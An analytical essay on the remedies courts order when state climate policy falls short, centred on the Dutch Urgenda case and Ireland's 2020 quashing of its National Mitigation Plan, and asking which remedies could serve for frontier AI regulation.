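# Court orders against inadequate climate policy, and which of them could work for frontier AI

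## What courts can order when a state's policy on a risk falls short

People and organisations worldwide had filed 3,096 lawsuits about climate change by June 2025, nearly two-thirds of them in the United States, according to Bookman, Doyle and colleagues in *Let the courts decide?*. A much smaller group of cases challenges a whole country's climate policy. *Separation of Powers*, by Eckes, Nedevska and Setzer, counts more than seventy of these by May 2022. Since 2015, courts in several countries have upheld such claims, ruling that the state was doing too little. The judges then had to choose a remedy, the legal term for what a court orders after finding that someone broke the law. Some ordered an emissions cut of a stated size. Others cancelled a plan, gave parliament a deadline to amend a statute, or told the government to work out an adequate target itself.

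Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises the same question of what a court can order. Private companies build these models, and a claimant could argue that the state's rules for them, or its lack of rules, leave people exposed to serious danger. A court that agreed would have to choose among the same kinds of order, but it would have no agreed quantity, like tonnes of carbon dioxide, to write into them.

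### Breach and remedy

A judge in such a case must decide whether the state broke the law and, if it did, what the court should order. Claimants usually ask for a finding of breach and a remedy together, but the finding does not determine the remedy. Similarly, an engineer can prove that a dam is unsafe without settling whether the owner should repair it, lower the water or move the people below.

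Eckes and colleagues treat the finding of a breach and the imposing of an enforceable obligation as separate stages of a case, and some courts have stopped between them. In 2021 the Brussels Court of First Instance found that the Belgian federal state and the country's three regions had all breached their duty of care on climate. It then refused to order any particular cut in emissions, because it thought the figure was a matter for the legislature and the government. (An appeal court later disagreed.)

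In the United States, Judge Ann Aiken divided *Juliana v. United States*, a suit by young people against the federal government, into a liability phase and a remedy phase. According to the Environmental Law Institute, she planned to explore possible remedies in a separate proceeding if the case got that far. An appeals court dismissed the suit in 2020, before any trial on liability, ruling by two votes to one that judges have no power to order and supervise a climate plan for the whole government.

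### The duty to protect, and the limits on judges

In Europe many of these claims rest on the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that national courts apply alongside the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Article 2 protects life, and Article 8 protects private and family life and the home. Both articles forbid the state to do certain kinds of harm and also impose a positive obligation, a duty to protect people from a danger even when someone else creates it. A guide to the case law from the European Court of Human Rights (2025) describes what this duty requires. Under Article 2 the state must have laws and authorities capable of deterring threats to life, and for dangerous activities it needs rules on licensing, operation and supervision that fit the activity. The court looks at whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of the danger. Article 8 also covers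 harm that is not lethal, including pollution from private industry that the state has failed to regulate properly. In these cases the court considers whether the state struck a fair balance between the interests of the people affected and those of society as a whole. Under both articles the state normally chooses its own measures, and judges may not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on it.

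Two of the cases in the guide come from Russia. In 1999 a surveillance agency warned the authorities that a mudslide had damaged the dam protecting a town, and called for an early-warning system. The authorities neither repaired the dam nor set up the system, and mudslides killed several people the next summer. In the other case, managers released water from a reservoir during heavy rain in 2001 and flooded part of a city. The court found that the state had no clear framework for assessing the reservoir's risks and no coherent supervision of the people running it. It held that Russia had breached Article 2 in both cases. These cases were easier than a challenge to a national climate policy because the disasters had already happened and the judges could point to specific precautions that officials had neglected. The court upheld such a challenge in April 2024, in a case brought by an association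 of older Swiss women. Reich recounts in *Human rights as procedural due process in climate mitigation policies* that Switzerland had failed to meet its positive obligations under Article 8.

Separation of powers, the division of work between legislature, government and courts, limits what courts may order. Eckes (2021), in *The Urgenda Case is Separation of Powers at Work*, describes its purpose as keeping law and politics in tension so that neither dominates. Parliament gets its authority from elections, while judges get theirs from existing law and lose it if they start writing their own policy. The Dutch constitutional scholar Leonard Besselink, whose objections Eckes discusses, thinks climate judges have done this. In his view, a court has no authority to intervene when a political problem has many solutions, and it should not weigh society's competing interests in a suit brought by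 an organisation that cares about only one of them. Eckes replies that a court can hold the state to the minimum the law already requires and leave anything beyond that to politicians. That seems right, but it depends on judges being able to base the minimum on something other than their own opinion.

Courts also distinguish between how a government decided and what it decided. In a 2020 case about oil exploration licences, Norway's Supreme Court considered that judges need less restraint when reviewing procedure than when reviewing the political balancing of interests. Courts can therefore usually justify an order to redo a decision properly more easily than an order to reach a particular result.

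### The forms of order

This section uses a hypothetical example to explain real types of court order, roughly from least to most intrusive. An old dam stands above a town, and a private company runs it under a state licence. Inspectors have found cracks in the dam, and a court has just ruled that the state's safety policy is too weak.

A *declaration* is a ruling that conduct is unlawful, with no order to do anything. The court rules only that the ministry is breaking the law by tolerating the cracks. American courts can grant a declaration even when they refuse an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it (Environmental Law Institute, 2023). A declaration relies on the defendant to put things right once it knows the legal position, which it may not do. In 2021 an Australian judge recognised that the environment minister owed children a duty to avoid causing them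 personal harm, but declined to block the extension of a coal mine. The minister approved the extension anyway, and in 2022 an appeal court rejected the duty.

*Quashing* means cancelling a government decision or plan so that it has no legal effect and the government must make it again. The court cancels the dam safety plan because it names no repairs or dates, and the ministry has to write another. Quashing is most effective against a permission. A Kenyan tribunal cancelled the licence for the country's first coal-fired power plant because the authority had granted it without proper public participation. The cancellation removed the legal basis for building the plant. Quashing is less effective against a plan that is too weak. The town has no plan at all until the ministry writes a new one, which only has to fix the faults the judges identified.

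A *deadline order* avoids that gap. The court rules that a statute is unconstitutional but keeps it in force until the legislature amends it, which it must do by a set date. In the dam example, the court would rule that the Dams Act is unconstitutional because it lets old dams go uninspected, and would give parliament until the end of next year to amend it. Lawyers call this a suspended declaration of invalidity (Lozada Gomez and Çalı, 2025, *From Litigation to Implementation*).

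A *target-setting order* requires the state to set adequate targets by a certain date and to explain them, but does not specify what the targets must be. For example, the court orders the ministry to set, by 1 March, a maximum water level that keeps the town safe, and to publish its reasons.

A *quantified order* sets a number that the state must reach by a stated date, but lets the state choose how. For example, a court might order the state to lower the water by four metres by 1 October and let the ministry decide whether to open the sluices or divert the river. The Dutch courts used this form in *Urgenda*, the first successful case of its kind. Lozada Gomez and Çalı group quantified orders with orders that let the state set the number, since the state chooses the means under both. But the difference is large for a court that has to justify its order, because it needs evidence for four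 metres in particular unless the ministry has to produce the figure.

A court can add two further measures to an order to act. A *penalty payment* is a sum the state must pay for each period in which it fails to comply, such as 100,000 euros for every week after 1 October that the water is still too high. Under *supervision*, the court keeps the case open, demands reports and can issue further orders. For example, the ministry might have to report on the water level every three months, and the judges could step in if work stalled. According to the research institute BIICL, Canadian lawyers call this retention of jurisdiction or a structural injunction.

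Court supervision is limited by what the progress reports measure. In 2015 the Lahore High Court in Pakistan set up a commission to oversee the country's neglected climate policy. By 2017 the commission reported that 66 per cent of the priority actions were complete, but Asghar Leghari, the farmer who had brought the case, has since expressed doubt about the ruling's real-world effect. Lozada Gomez and Çalı write that Colombia's government held the consultations that the Supreme Court had ordered on saving the Amazon forest, but failed to take meaningful measures against deforestation.

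### Four questions to put to any order

Two orders of the same form can differ a good deal in strictness. Four questions reveal the differences.

A court can leave the goal, the numerical target and the means to the state, or choose some of them itself. Choosing the means is the riskiest. In 2021, India's Supreme Court tried to save the great Indian bustard, an endangered bird, by restricting overhead power lines across a vast area and ordering existing lines to be moved underground within a year. The area held a large share of the country's solar and wind potential, and in 2024 the court modified its order at the government's request.

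A court may measure a state's policy against a human right, an article of the constitution or a framework law, which is a statute that sets long-term goals and obliges the government to adopt plans to reach them. A framework law makes the judges' work easier because parliament has already set the standard. A right to life contains no figure, so a court that wants one has to derive it from something else, such as a scientific finding that governments have endorsed.

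A specific deadline in a court order at least makes delay visible. Nepal's Supreme Court set no date in 2018 when it ordered new climate legislation "as soon as possible". The government got two related acts passed in 2019, but six years later Lozada Gomez and Çalı found it still reluctant to adopt the climate law itself. A deadline that comes too soon, like the one-year limit for India's power lines, can force the court to back down.

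When a state doesn't comply with an order, sometimes very little happens unless the claimant goes back to court. The Strasbourg court leaves the follow-up of its judgments to the Committee of Ministers, a body of representatives of the member governments. In March 2025, the committee found that Switzerland had not yet complied with the climate ruling.

For the basic forms, without penalty payments or supervision, the typical answers are these:

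| Form of order | Who chooses the content | What the court measures the response against | Deadline | On default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The state | The duty the state breached | None | The claimant must return to court |
| Quashing | The government, which must avoid the faults the court found | The statute or duty governing the decision | Often none | No valid plan or permit exists |
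| Deadline order | The legislature | The constitution | In the ruling | The statute may lapse |
| Target-setting order | The government | A test of adequacy | In the order | A new dispute, often about whether the target is adequate |
| Quantified order | The court for the number, the state for the means | The number | In the order | The shortfall is plain, and the claimant can seek enforcement |

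If a court gives parliament a deadline to fix a weak safety law, and the law lapses because parliament misses that deadline, the people who sued may end up with less protection than they had before.

### Which court can order what

Not every court can issue every kind of order. A civil court hears disputes between parties, and in many countries the state can be a defendant there much as a company can. The court can order the defendant to do something and, where national law permits, attach a penalty payment, but it cannot normally strike down a statute for everyone. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that Dutch civil courts also may not order the state to enact legislation. They can still order a result and leave the state to decide whether it needs a new law to achieve it. Eckes defends this distinction, but Besselink thinks such an order still amounts to an instruction to the legislature.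 That objection has some force when legislation is the only practical way left to comply.

Administrative courts review the decisions of ministries and public authorities. Their standard remedy is to quash a decision, but some, including the French courts, can also order the government to act and fine it if it does not. Constitutional courts test statutes against the constitution, so deadline orders come mainly from them. The Dutch constitution forbids judges to test acts of parliament against it but lets them apply treaties, which is one reason the Dutch climate case was decided under the European Convention. In Ireland the same senior judges hear all three kinds of case, and the available orders depend on the type of claim.

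## The Netherlands, 2015 to 2019: an order to reach a number

Urgenda is a Dutch foundation that campaigns for a sustainable economy. In November 2012 it asked the prime minister to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to 40 per cent below their 1990 level by 2020. A state secretary replied that she shared its worries about weak international action, but the government kept its lower target. On 20 November 2013 the foundation filed a summons against the state, which Urgenda (2014) later published in English. It asked the court to order a cut of 40 per cent, or at least 25 per cent.

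Nineteen months later, The Hague District Court (2015) ordered the state to limit "the joint volume of Dutch annual greenhouse gas emissions" to at least 25 per cent below its 1990 level by the end of 2020. The order applied immediately, even while the state appealed. It carried no penalty payment, and the judges did not ask for progress reports.

The state appealed twice and lost both times. The order stayed the same, but its legal basis changed. The District Court had relied on the general duty of care in Dutch tort law, because it thought a foundation has no right to life or family life of its own. The Hague Court of Appeal (2018) based the order on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention instead. Dutch law lets an interest group sue on behalf of residents, and the residents have those rights. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld this reasoning on 20 December, a year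 before the deadline.

The two sides agreed on most of the science. Both accepted that warming endangered people in the Netherlands and that emissions had to fall by 80 to 95 per cent by 2050. They disagreed about how much of that cut had to be made by 2020.

### Deriving the 25 per cent

To quantify the state's duty, the judges started from the goal of keeping warming below 2°C, which governments had adopted at the UN climate conference in Cancún in 2010. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had concluded that greenhouse gases would have to level off at about 450 parts per million of the atmosphere for a roughly even chance of staying below that limit.

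A table in the same IPCC report, which the District Court reproduced in its judgment, showed how far developed countries as a group would have to cut their emissions below 1990 levels by 2020. The range was 25 to 40 per cent to reach 450 parts per million, and 10 to 30 per cent to reach 550. Researchers had divided the effort between regions using several methods and different assumptions, and the ranges cover their results. The 25 per cent is therefore the mildest result for the 450 goal and does not mark a threshold in the climate system.

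The Supreme Court accepted that the table bound nobody, then asked whether governments had endorsed the range so widely that judges should use it to interpret the convention. The Strasbourg court similarly looks for common ground among states, sometimes in texts that have no legal force. The first endorsement, at Bali in 2007, was weak. Governments referred to the relevant pages of the IPCC report in a footnote, and those pages also contain a wider range of 10 to 40 per cent for less strict goals. Later conferences were more explicit. In Cancún, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, an emissions treaty from 1997, cited the 25 to 40 per cent range and urged developed countries to raise their pledges towards it. In Durban a year later, they adopted the aim of cutting emissions by "at least" that much, and conferences up to Paris in 2015 repeated the need for it.

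The state objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group, so one country could do less if others did more. The Supreme Court agreed that the range covers the group. But the climate treaties make each country responsible for its own share, and the state did not claim that other countries had agreed to take on part of the Dutch share. Dutch emissions per person were also among the highest in the world, which made a below-average effort hard to defend.

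Another objection was that the IPCC's next report, from 2013 and 2014, had made the table out of date. That report gave no figures for 2020, and 87 per cent of its scenarios for the 2°C goal assumed that people would later remove carbon dioxide from the air. No technology could yet do this on the necessary scale, so the judges thought it irresponsible to base policy on those scenarios.

The state's own record probably hurt its case more than any IPCC table did. Until 2011 it aimed to cut emissions by 30 per cent by 2020. In 2009 the environment minister told parliament that other developed countries were offering too little, because a credible path to 2°C required a cut of 25 to 40 per cent. The government then lowered its target to the EU's common 20 per cent, and it never explained to the courts why a figure it had called too low was now enough.

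The state's main answer was that it could cut faster after 2020 and end up in the same place. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for hundreds of years, so the total emitted along the way matters. Suppose two countries each emit 200 million tonnes a year and must reach 100 million in ten years. The one that cuts steadily emits about 1,500 million tonnes over the decade, while the one that waits until the last moment emits nearly 2,000 million. The Supreme Court noted that the state had not said which later measures would make up for the delay, only that there were "certainly possibilities". The state had even told the appeal judges that a straight line to its own 2050 target passed through a 28 per cent cut in 2020.

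This left a range from which the courts had to pick a figure. The District Court noted that nobody had shown the old 30 per cent target to be unattainable, but it ordered only 25 per cent because a higher figure would have intruded on the state's freedom to make policy. Urgenda did not appeal on this point, so the Court of Appeal could not award more. The Supreme Court held that judges may determine a country's minimum share only in clear-cut cases, and that this was one.

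Even then, the state could have avoided the 25 per cent target by showing that a smaller cut was responsible policy, or that the target imposed an impossible or disproportionate burden. It cited only the shortage of time and the competitive position of Dutch firms as evidence of such a burden. The judges replied that the order dated from 2015 and that other EU countries had much stricter climate policies.

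The figure became binding because of an unusual combination of facts. An intergovernmental body had published it, governments had repeated it for years, and the defendant had once had a higher target and could not explain why it had abandoned it. Governments have not endorsed a comparable number for frontier AI.

### The "drop in the ocean" defence

The state also argued that an order would achieve nothing. The Netherlands produced about 0.5 per cent of the world's emissions. The state calculated that meeting Urgenda's range would cut emissions by 23.75 to 49.32 megatonnes up to 2020, or 0.04 to 0.09 per cent of the global total. It argued that staying below 2°C would depend on larger countries.

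The District Court rejected this because every emission, however small, adds to the concentration in the air. It drew on a 1988 Dutch ruling about pollution from potash mines, under which a polluter cannot avoid liability by pointing out that its contribution is minor. The Supreme Court added that if a small share were a defence, almost any country could use it to avoid doing its part. It also reasoned that "no reduction is negligible", because each tonne saved leaves more room in the carbon budget, the total that the world can still emit without passing a given temperature.

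That seems right for greenhouse gases, since a tonne warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. The argument weakens if cutting emissions at home merely moves them abroad, and the state also raised this objection. In response, the District Court cited research that put such leakage at 12 per cent on average. Leakage turned out to be a much bigger problem for the measures the state eventually chose.

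### The order in megatonnes

The order fixed a percentage, and the tonnage behind it changed while the case was running. When the first judgment came, the official inventory put Dutch emissions in 1990 at 211.8 megatonnes, according to Mayer (2022), in *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change*. A cut of 25 per cent meant a ceiling of about 159. The government expected to emit 176 in 2020, so it had some 17 megatonnes still to find. (The state's larger figure of 23.75 may come from the gloomier end of its forecast, a cut of only 14 per cent.)

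By the time of the 2018 and 2019 judgments, the forecast cut had risen to 23 per cent. The table converts this to tonnes using the later estimate of 1990 emissions, 220.5 megatonnes.

| | 1990 level (Mt) | Ceiling under the order (Mt) | Forecast or result (Mt) | Distance from the ceiling (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2020 at the 2015 judgment | 211.8 | 158.9 | 176.0 (17% cut) | 17.1 over |
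| Forecast for 2020 at the 2018 and 2019 judgments | 220.5 | 165.4 | 169.8 (23% cut) | 4.4 over |
| Result for 2020 | 220.5 | 165.4 | 164.3 (25.5% cut) | 1.1 under |
| Estimate for 2021 | 220.5 | 165.4 | 167.8 (23.9% cut) | 2.4 over |

The forecasts were imprecise. In 2018 the predicted cut in emissions ranged from 19 to 27 per cent, so the country might have ended up anywhere from 13 megatonnes above the ceiling to 4 below it.

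Much of the apparent progress after 2015 came from a change in how emissions were calculated. Statisticians had revised the 1990 figure upwards, so the same emissions in 2020 counted as a deeper cut. This raised the ceiling on 2020 emissions by 6.5 megatonnes without any change to the order. The Supreme Court remarked that the new method brought the required percentage closer even though the real situation was more serious.

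The order also left open what to count. Mayer points out that none of the three judgments defined "Dutch" emissions. The government, though it was the defendant, decided how to measure its own compliance. Its choices were sensible. It used the inventory it sends to the UN each year, left out forestry and land use, and read "at the end of 2020" as the whole of that year.

### The bar on orders to legislate

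The state's last objection was to the remedy. It argued that many of the possible measures would require new statutes, and that the order therefore broke the 2003 rule against telling the state to legislate. That rule comes from *Waterpakt*, a dispute about how the Netherlands should carry out an EU directive. Both sides in that case agreed that compliance required an act of parliament, Eckes explains, but the Supreme Court refused to order one.

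It reasoned that judges should not intervene in the political process of deciding whether to pass a law. It also reasoned that a civil judgment binds only the parties to the case, while a statute binds everyone, including people who had no chance to be heard.

In *Urgenda* the Supreme Court started from the general rule in the Dutch Civil Code that a court can order anyone with a legal duty, including the state, to perform it. *Waterpakt* was an exception to that rule, so the court had to decide how far the exception reached. It concluded that the two reasons for the exception apply only when a court dictates what a law must contain. Dutch judges could already disregard a statute that conflicts with a treaty, and declare that the state is acting unlawfully by failing to legislate. They could also order the state to reach a goal, as long as parliament kept control over the content of any law.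 On this reading, a court may order the state to cut emissions by a quarter, but may not order parliament to tax carbon at 50 euros a tonne.

Besselink (2022), in *The National and EU Targets for Reduction of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Infringe the ECHR*, notes that *Urgenda* made the prohibition on ordering legislation much narrower. Earlier cases had prohibited courts from ordering that an act of parliament be passed to carry out an international obligation. After *Urgenda*, the prohibition covers only orders that specify what the act must say.

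Eckes thinks the two cases differ. In *Waterpakt* the state could comply only by passing a statute, whereas almost any measure that changes behaviour changes emissions, and a government can take some of those measures by decree. She adds that the state would have had many more options if it had started in 2015. She also cites a vote in January 2021, when parliament declared the execution of the ruling "controversial" and so stopped the caretaker government from carrying it out. She argues that the controversy must have been about the means, since nobody can seriously dispute that a state must obey its courts, but this is a generous reading of what members of parliament meant.

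Eckes has the stronger argument on the narrow point about legislation. Some of the tools the state later used needed a statute, but the largest in money terms was an increase in a subsidy budget. The court left the state more room to choose its tools than it would have if it had wanted to write the law itself.

### Who chose the target?

Besselink objects mainly to the number. He thinks leaving the means open does not help much if the judges have already replaced the target that government and parliament chose. He also considers the scientific basis thin. The 25 to 40 per cent range appears in one table in a report of nearly 3,000 pages. L. Meyer, who helped write the report, wrote after the first judgment that the estimate had been too weakly supported for the main text, and that a range of 10 to 80 per cent would have been better science. Besselink also notes that Britain set itself a minimum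 of 26 per cent in 2008 and raised it to 34 per cent a year later. He argues that if a country can reasonably choose between such figures, the choice is political.

The Netherlands decided to lower its target in 2011, when Europe was in a debt crisis and the new Dutch government had promised austerity. Parliament broadly supported giving climate no special priority over schools, health care and social security. Besselink calls the decision regrettable but democratically legitimate. He doubts that human rights law gives a basis for treating a cut of 25 per cent as lawful and one of 23 per cent as unlawful. The official forecast was 23 per cent when the last two courts ruled.

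Eckes thinks judges should enforce only a legal minimum, but replies that a range starting at 25 per cent is about as clear a minimum as there could be. In principle, the state could have done less than that minimum if it had given a convincing justification. Eckes argues this because people whose rights a government restricts are entitled to reasons, and courts exist partly to make governments give them.

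The courts relied on governments' adoption of the table at least as much as on its science. Had they relied on the science alone, Meyer's criticism would severely undermine their reasoning. But those governments had deliberately kept their conference resolutions non-binding, and the Supreme Court acknowledged that they had political reasons for doing so. A government that has seen a court turn such a resolution into a legal minimum may be slower to endorse the next one.

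The Dutch rulings also seem inconsistent. In 2019 the same appeal court in The Hague refused to order stricter measures against air pollution under the same two articles of the convention. Besselink cites an official European estimate that polluted air caused more than 12,000 early deaths in the Netherlands in 2014. The World Health Organization had published numerical limits for air quality, so the claimants could offer the court a number. The judges noted that the state met the EU's minimum standards and was moving towards stricter ones, although similar arguments had failed in *Urgenda*. The Supreme Court described climate change as an exceptional situation, but it did not explain how judges should identify other exceptional situations.

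Eckes's point about justification is the strongest defence of the ruling. The state went through three courts without explaining why 20 per cent was enough, and it is reasonable to hold that against it. But the argument supports a milder remedy equally well, which is to order the state to give its reasons. A Dutch court did roughly this in the Bonaire case of 2026, when it told the state to set and justify new targets.

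### What the state did

The government promised in 2015 to start carrying out the judgment while it appealed. Mayer found that it took no actual measures until 2019. By then, more than three of the five and a half years it had to comply had passed.

It could do this at little legal risk. The order contained no intermediate targets, so Urgenda could not point to a missed target before the end of 2020. The first official estimate for 2020, in March 2021, was a cut of 24.5 per cent, which would have been a breach. The estimate was revised to 25.4 per cent that September, and the figure in the April 2022 inventory was 25.5 per cent. Given the uncertainty in the inventory, Mayer estimates a 69 per cent chance that the country met the target.

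When the government did act, it first ordered the Hemweg coal plant to close by the end of 2019 instead of 2024. The plant stopped operating three days after the final judgment. In March 2020 the government doubled that year's budget for renewable energy subsidies from 2 to 4 billion euros, as International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* records. It also extended a tax on waste disposal to imported waste.

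Other measures came too late to count towards the 2020 target. An act of July 2021 capped coal plants' carbon dioxide emissions for 2022 to 2024 at 35 per cent of their earlier level. A rule on biofuel for inland shipping was to start only in 2023. The government also lowered the daytime speed limit on motorways in the same period, but because of a separate ruling on nitrogen pollution.

The rest of the reduction was mostly luck. Dutch emissions fell by 9 per cent between 2019 and 2020, an exceptional drop for a single year. Covid-19 restrictions kept people at home, and transport emissions fell by 15 per cent. Natural gas was also unusually cheap, so electricity companies burned less coal, and energy industry emissions fell by 16 per cent. In 2021 gas prices rose, the economy recovered and the winter was cold, and emissions climbed back above the ceiling to an estimated 167.8 megatonnes.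 The order named only 2020, but the government assumed that it had to stay below the ceiling in later years too. International IDEA classes the ruling as implemented and notes the later rebound.

### How much the ruling itself contributed

Meeting a target after a court order does not prove that the order was the cause. Mayer tried to isolate the order's effect by estimating what emissions would have been without each of the three main measures.

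For example, Mayer credits the closure of the Hemweg plant's coal unit with saving about 1.2 megatonnes in 2020, rather than the full amount of about 2.4 megatonnes that the unit emitted in 2019. He assumed that if the unit had stayed open, its emissions would have fallen as much as those of Amercentrale, a coal plant of similar age and efficiency that did stay open. Amercentrale's emissions fell by 49 per cent in 2020 because of cheap gas, expensive emission permits and a switch to biomass.

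The subsidies had almost no effect in time. The government committed only 1.2 billion euros of the extra money. Judging by the results of the whole programme, the projects it funded should eventually save nearly 0.4 megatonnes a year, but officials approved them only in September 2020. Mayer attributes a saving of 0.01 megatonnes to them for that year. The waste tax saved only about 0.03 megatonnes, because importers had contracts running for several years.

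The total is 1.3 megatonnes before the parts are rounded, or 0.6 per cent of 1990 emissions. That is very little compared with the gap of 17 megatonnes in 2015, but slightly more than the 1.1 megatonnes by which the country got under the ceiling. Taken literally, Mayer's own figures imply that the Netherlands would have narrowly missed the target without the measures. Nobody can be sure, because the inventory's margin of error is about 4 megatonnes either way.

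The result looks worse for the climate. Mayer assumes that imported electricity replaced the power from Hemweg, which moved emissions across the border. Some of the waste that the Netherlands no longer burned for energy went to British landfills, where it did more damage to the climate. He estimates that the measures will raise global emissions by a total of 0.3 megatonnes between 2020 and 2029. He thinks this happens when judges impose a target at short notice, because the state looks for whatever lowers national emissions in time. But the first judgment had given the state more than five years, and the government itself caused much of the hurry.

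Mayer's figures cover only the measures the government took to comply, not any influence on wider policy, which is much harder to measure. In 2019 the Netherlands adopted a Climate Act and a national climate agreement, with a target of 49 per cent for 2030. The government was already preparing both before the final judgment, but International IDEA believes the case added pressure to speed them up. Mayer accepts that the case raised awareness, but thinks it may equally have held climate policy back by interfering with international negotiations and using up political support on measures that did not work.

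## Ireland, 2020: a national plan quashed for vagueness

In 2017 the campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment sued the Irish government over the National Mitigation Plan, the country's plan for cutting emissions. The group asked the High Court to quash the plan and, if appropriate, order a new one, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Friends of the Irish Environment v. Ireland*. The High Court dismissed the claim in September 2019. Three months later the Dutch Supreme Court ruled for Urgenda, and the Irish group relied heavily on that judgment in its appeal. It argued that if the Dutch judges had read the European Convention on Human Rights correctly, Ireland was breaching it too.

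On 31 July 2020, the Supreme Court of Ireland quashed the plan under a 2015 Irish statute. It did not rely on the Convention or order a specific emissions cut. Chief Justice Clarke wrote the judgment in *Friends of the Irish Environment CLG v The Government of Ireland* (2020) for a unanimous court of seven.

### What the 2015 Act required

The Climate Action and Low Carbon Development Act 2015 was a framework law that required Ireland to become a "low carbon, climate resilient and environmentally sustainable economy" by the end of 2050. The Act did not specify how low emissions had to be, and it set no interim targets. A 2014 government policy statement aimed to cut carbon dioxide from electricity, buildings and transport by at least 80 per cent from 1990 levels, but parliament did not write that figure into the Act's goal.

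The Act was stricter about planning. The environment minister had to submit a national mitigation plan to the government within 18 months, and a new one at least every five years. Each plan had to specify how the government proposed to reach the 2050 goal, which policies it thought this would require, and what each minister would do in their sector. The minister also had to publish a draft and consider the public's comments on it.

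The government adopted its first plan in 2017. It repeated the commitment to 2050 but expected emissions to rise in its early years. The campaigners objected that warming depends on the total emitted along the way, the argument that had succeeded in the Netherlands. The government replied that the plan was a living document and that later versions would do more. The High Court judge agreed with the government. He saw the plan as a first step in a long process, and pointed out that the Act did not oblige the government to meet any intermediate target.

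### The test of a reasonable reader

In the Supreme Court, the government's main defence was that the plan contained policy and that judges do not review policy. It conceded that a court could intervene if, for example, the minister had skipped the public consultation, but argued that judges could review only the procedure, not the plan's contents.

Clarke answered that a policy becomes law once parliament enacts it. The government could still decide some of the plan's contents. For example, the Act did not say how much farming should cut emissions compared with transport, and a court might not be entitled to review that choice. But the Act required a plan to specify how the country would reach the goal, so whether a plan did this, or "does what it says on the statutory tin", was a question of law.

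The Act did not define "specify", so the judges then had to decide how much detail a plan needed. Clarke reasoned from the Act's purpose. Parliament had required public consultation and a published plan, so it must have wanted people to know what the government intended. Voters who dislike a plan can elect a government with a better one, but only if they can tell what the plan is. He concluded that a plan must contain enough detail for "a reasonable and interested member of the public" to know how the government means to reach the goal. That person should also be able to judge whether the plan is realistic and whether they agree with its policies.

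This applied to the whole period up to 2050, so the 2017 plan should have covered 33 years, even though a new plan was due every five years. Clarke accepted that the plan could give less detail about the 2040s than about the next few years.

Measured this way, the plan "falls a long way short". Its introduction said that it was not "prudent or even possible" to specify detailed measures for the entire period. The agriculture chapter proposed further research into beef genomics and into what keeps farmers out of environmental schemes. It also promised to improve the exchange of knowledge with farmers by developing a network of public agencies. Clarke called significant parts of the plan "excessively vague or aspirational".

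Although nobody knows which technologies will work in thirty years, Clarke said the government could still give its best current estimate, with as many qualifications as it liked. For example, a plan might state that the government hopes to remove two million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2040, and that farming and transport will have to cut emissions further if the technology falls short. A reader could then decide whether to believe it. The government also pointed to a more detailed climate plan it had published in 2019, but Clarke did not accept that plan as a substitute because it had not gone through the consultation the Act required.

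Clarke gave significant weight to the Climate Change Advisory Council, a body set up under the same Act. In the report he quoted, the council complained that Ireland's carbon dioxide emissions were rising by 2 million tonnes a year when they should have been falling by 1 million. That is good evidence that Irish policy was failing, but it is odd to rely on it in a ruling about vagueness, since a clear plan can also fail. A government could probably pass Clarke's test with a slow and risky route to 2050, as long as it described the route in full. He left it to the public to decide what to do about a plan they understood and disliked.

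### What the court refused and what it left open

The campaigners had also argued that the plan breached the rights to life and bodily integrity in the Irish constitution, and Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court did not rule on this argument because it held that the group lacked standing, the legal entitlement to bring that part of the claim.

Irish law normally lets people rely only on their own constitutional rights. Friends of the Irish Environment accepted that, as a company, it had no right to life or bodily integrity. Irish courts had made exceptions for those who could hardly sue for themselves, letting an anti-abortion group act for the unborn and a prison reform charity act for prisoners with psychiatric illnesses. Clarke saw no such difficulty here, because a very large number of people in Ireland could have brought the case with the group's support.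 The group's only explanation for suing in its own name was that it wanted to protect individuals from paying the costs if they lost. Clarke did not think that was enough, and he rejected the Convention claims for the same reason.

The Dutch courts had decided the same human rights argument for Urgenda, a very similar group.

The court also refused to recognise a constitutional right to a healthy environment. A High Court judge had found in 2017 that the constitution implied a right to an environment consistent with human dignity. Clarke objected that nobody had explained what this right would add to the rights to life and bodily integrity, and that it was unnecessary if it added nothing. The group's lawyers had conceded that the right would make no difference in this case. Clarke also observed that most countries with such a right had written it expressly into their constitutions, which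 allows people to debate its wording and vote on it.

Environmental lawyers had mixed feelings about the ruling. IUCN's *The Irish Supreme Court Judgment in Climate Case Ireland* calls it "One Step Forward and Two Steps Back" in its subtitle, though "Two Steps Back" seems too harsh. Clarke wrote that if individuals had sued, the court would have had to consider when a weak climate policy interferes with the right to life. The court neither followed nor rejected the Dutch reasoning, and individuals could still raise the question in a new claim.

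### Why quashing caused less friction

Clarke took the separation of powers seriously and warned against letting political questions drift into the courts, which was one of his reasons for being strict about standing and new rights. Yet he could rule against the government without provoking the dispute that followed *Urgenda* over who should choose the target. Parliament had already set the goal, so the Irish judges did not have to choose one, and they did not choose any measures either. They only quashed the plan. The Act required the government to write another, but the government remained free to decide what went into it.

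This restraint made the order weak. The judgment set no date for the new plan and did not require the faster emissions cuts that the campaigners had wanted.

Quashing also requires an existing plan and a standard to measure it against. Clarke said that difficult questions might arise if a government announced, purely as a matter of policy, that it would publish a plan and then published a poor one, but he did not have to answer them because Ireland had legislation. Without a statute, a judge has no list of required contents to check the plan against. Anyone who wanted to challenge a policy on frontier AI in this way would first need to find a statute that requires the state to plan for it.

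### A better plan and a harder case

Ireland rewrote its climate law in 2021. The amended Act provides for carbon budgets, which cap the country's total emissions over five years, and for a ceiling on each sector. Its target is a 51 per cent cut in emissions by 2030 compared with 2018. The government must publish a Climate Action Plan every year and "ensure" that the plan is consistent with the carbon budgets. The ruling was at most one cause of the new law, because the coalition that took office a month before it had already promised a stronger one.

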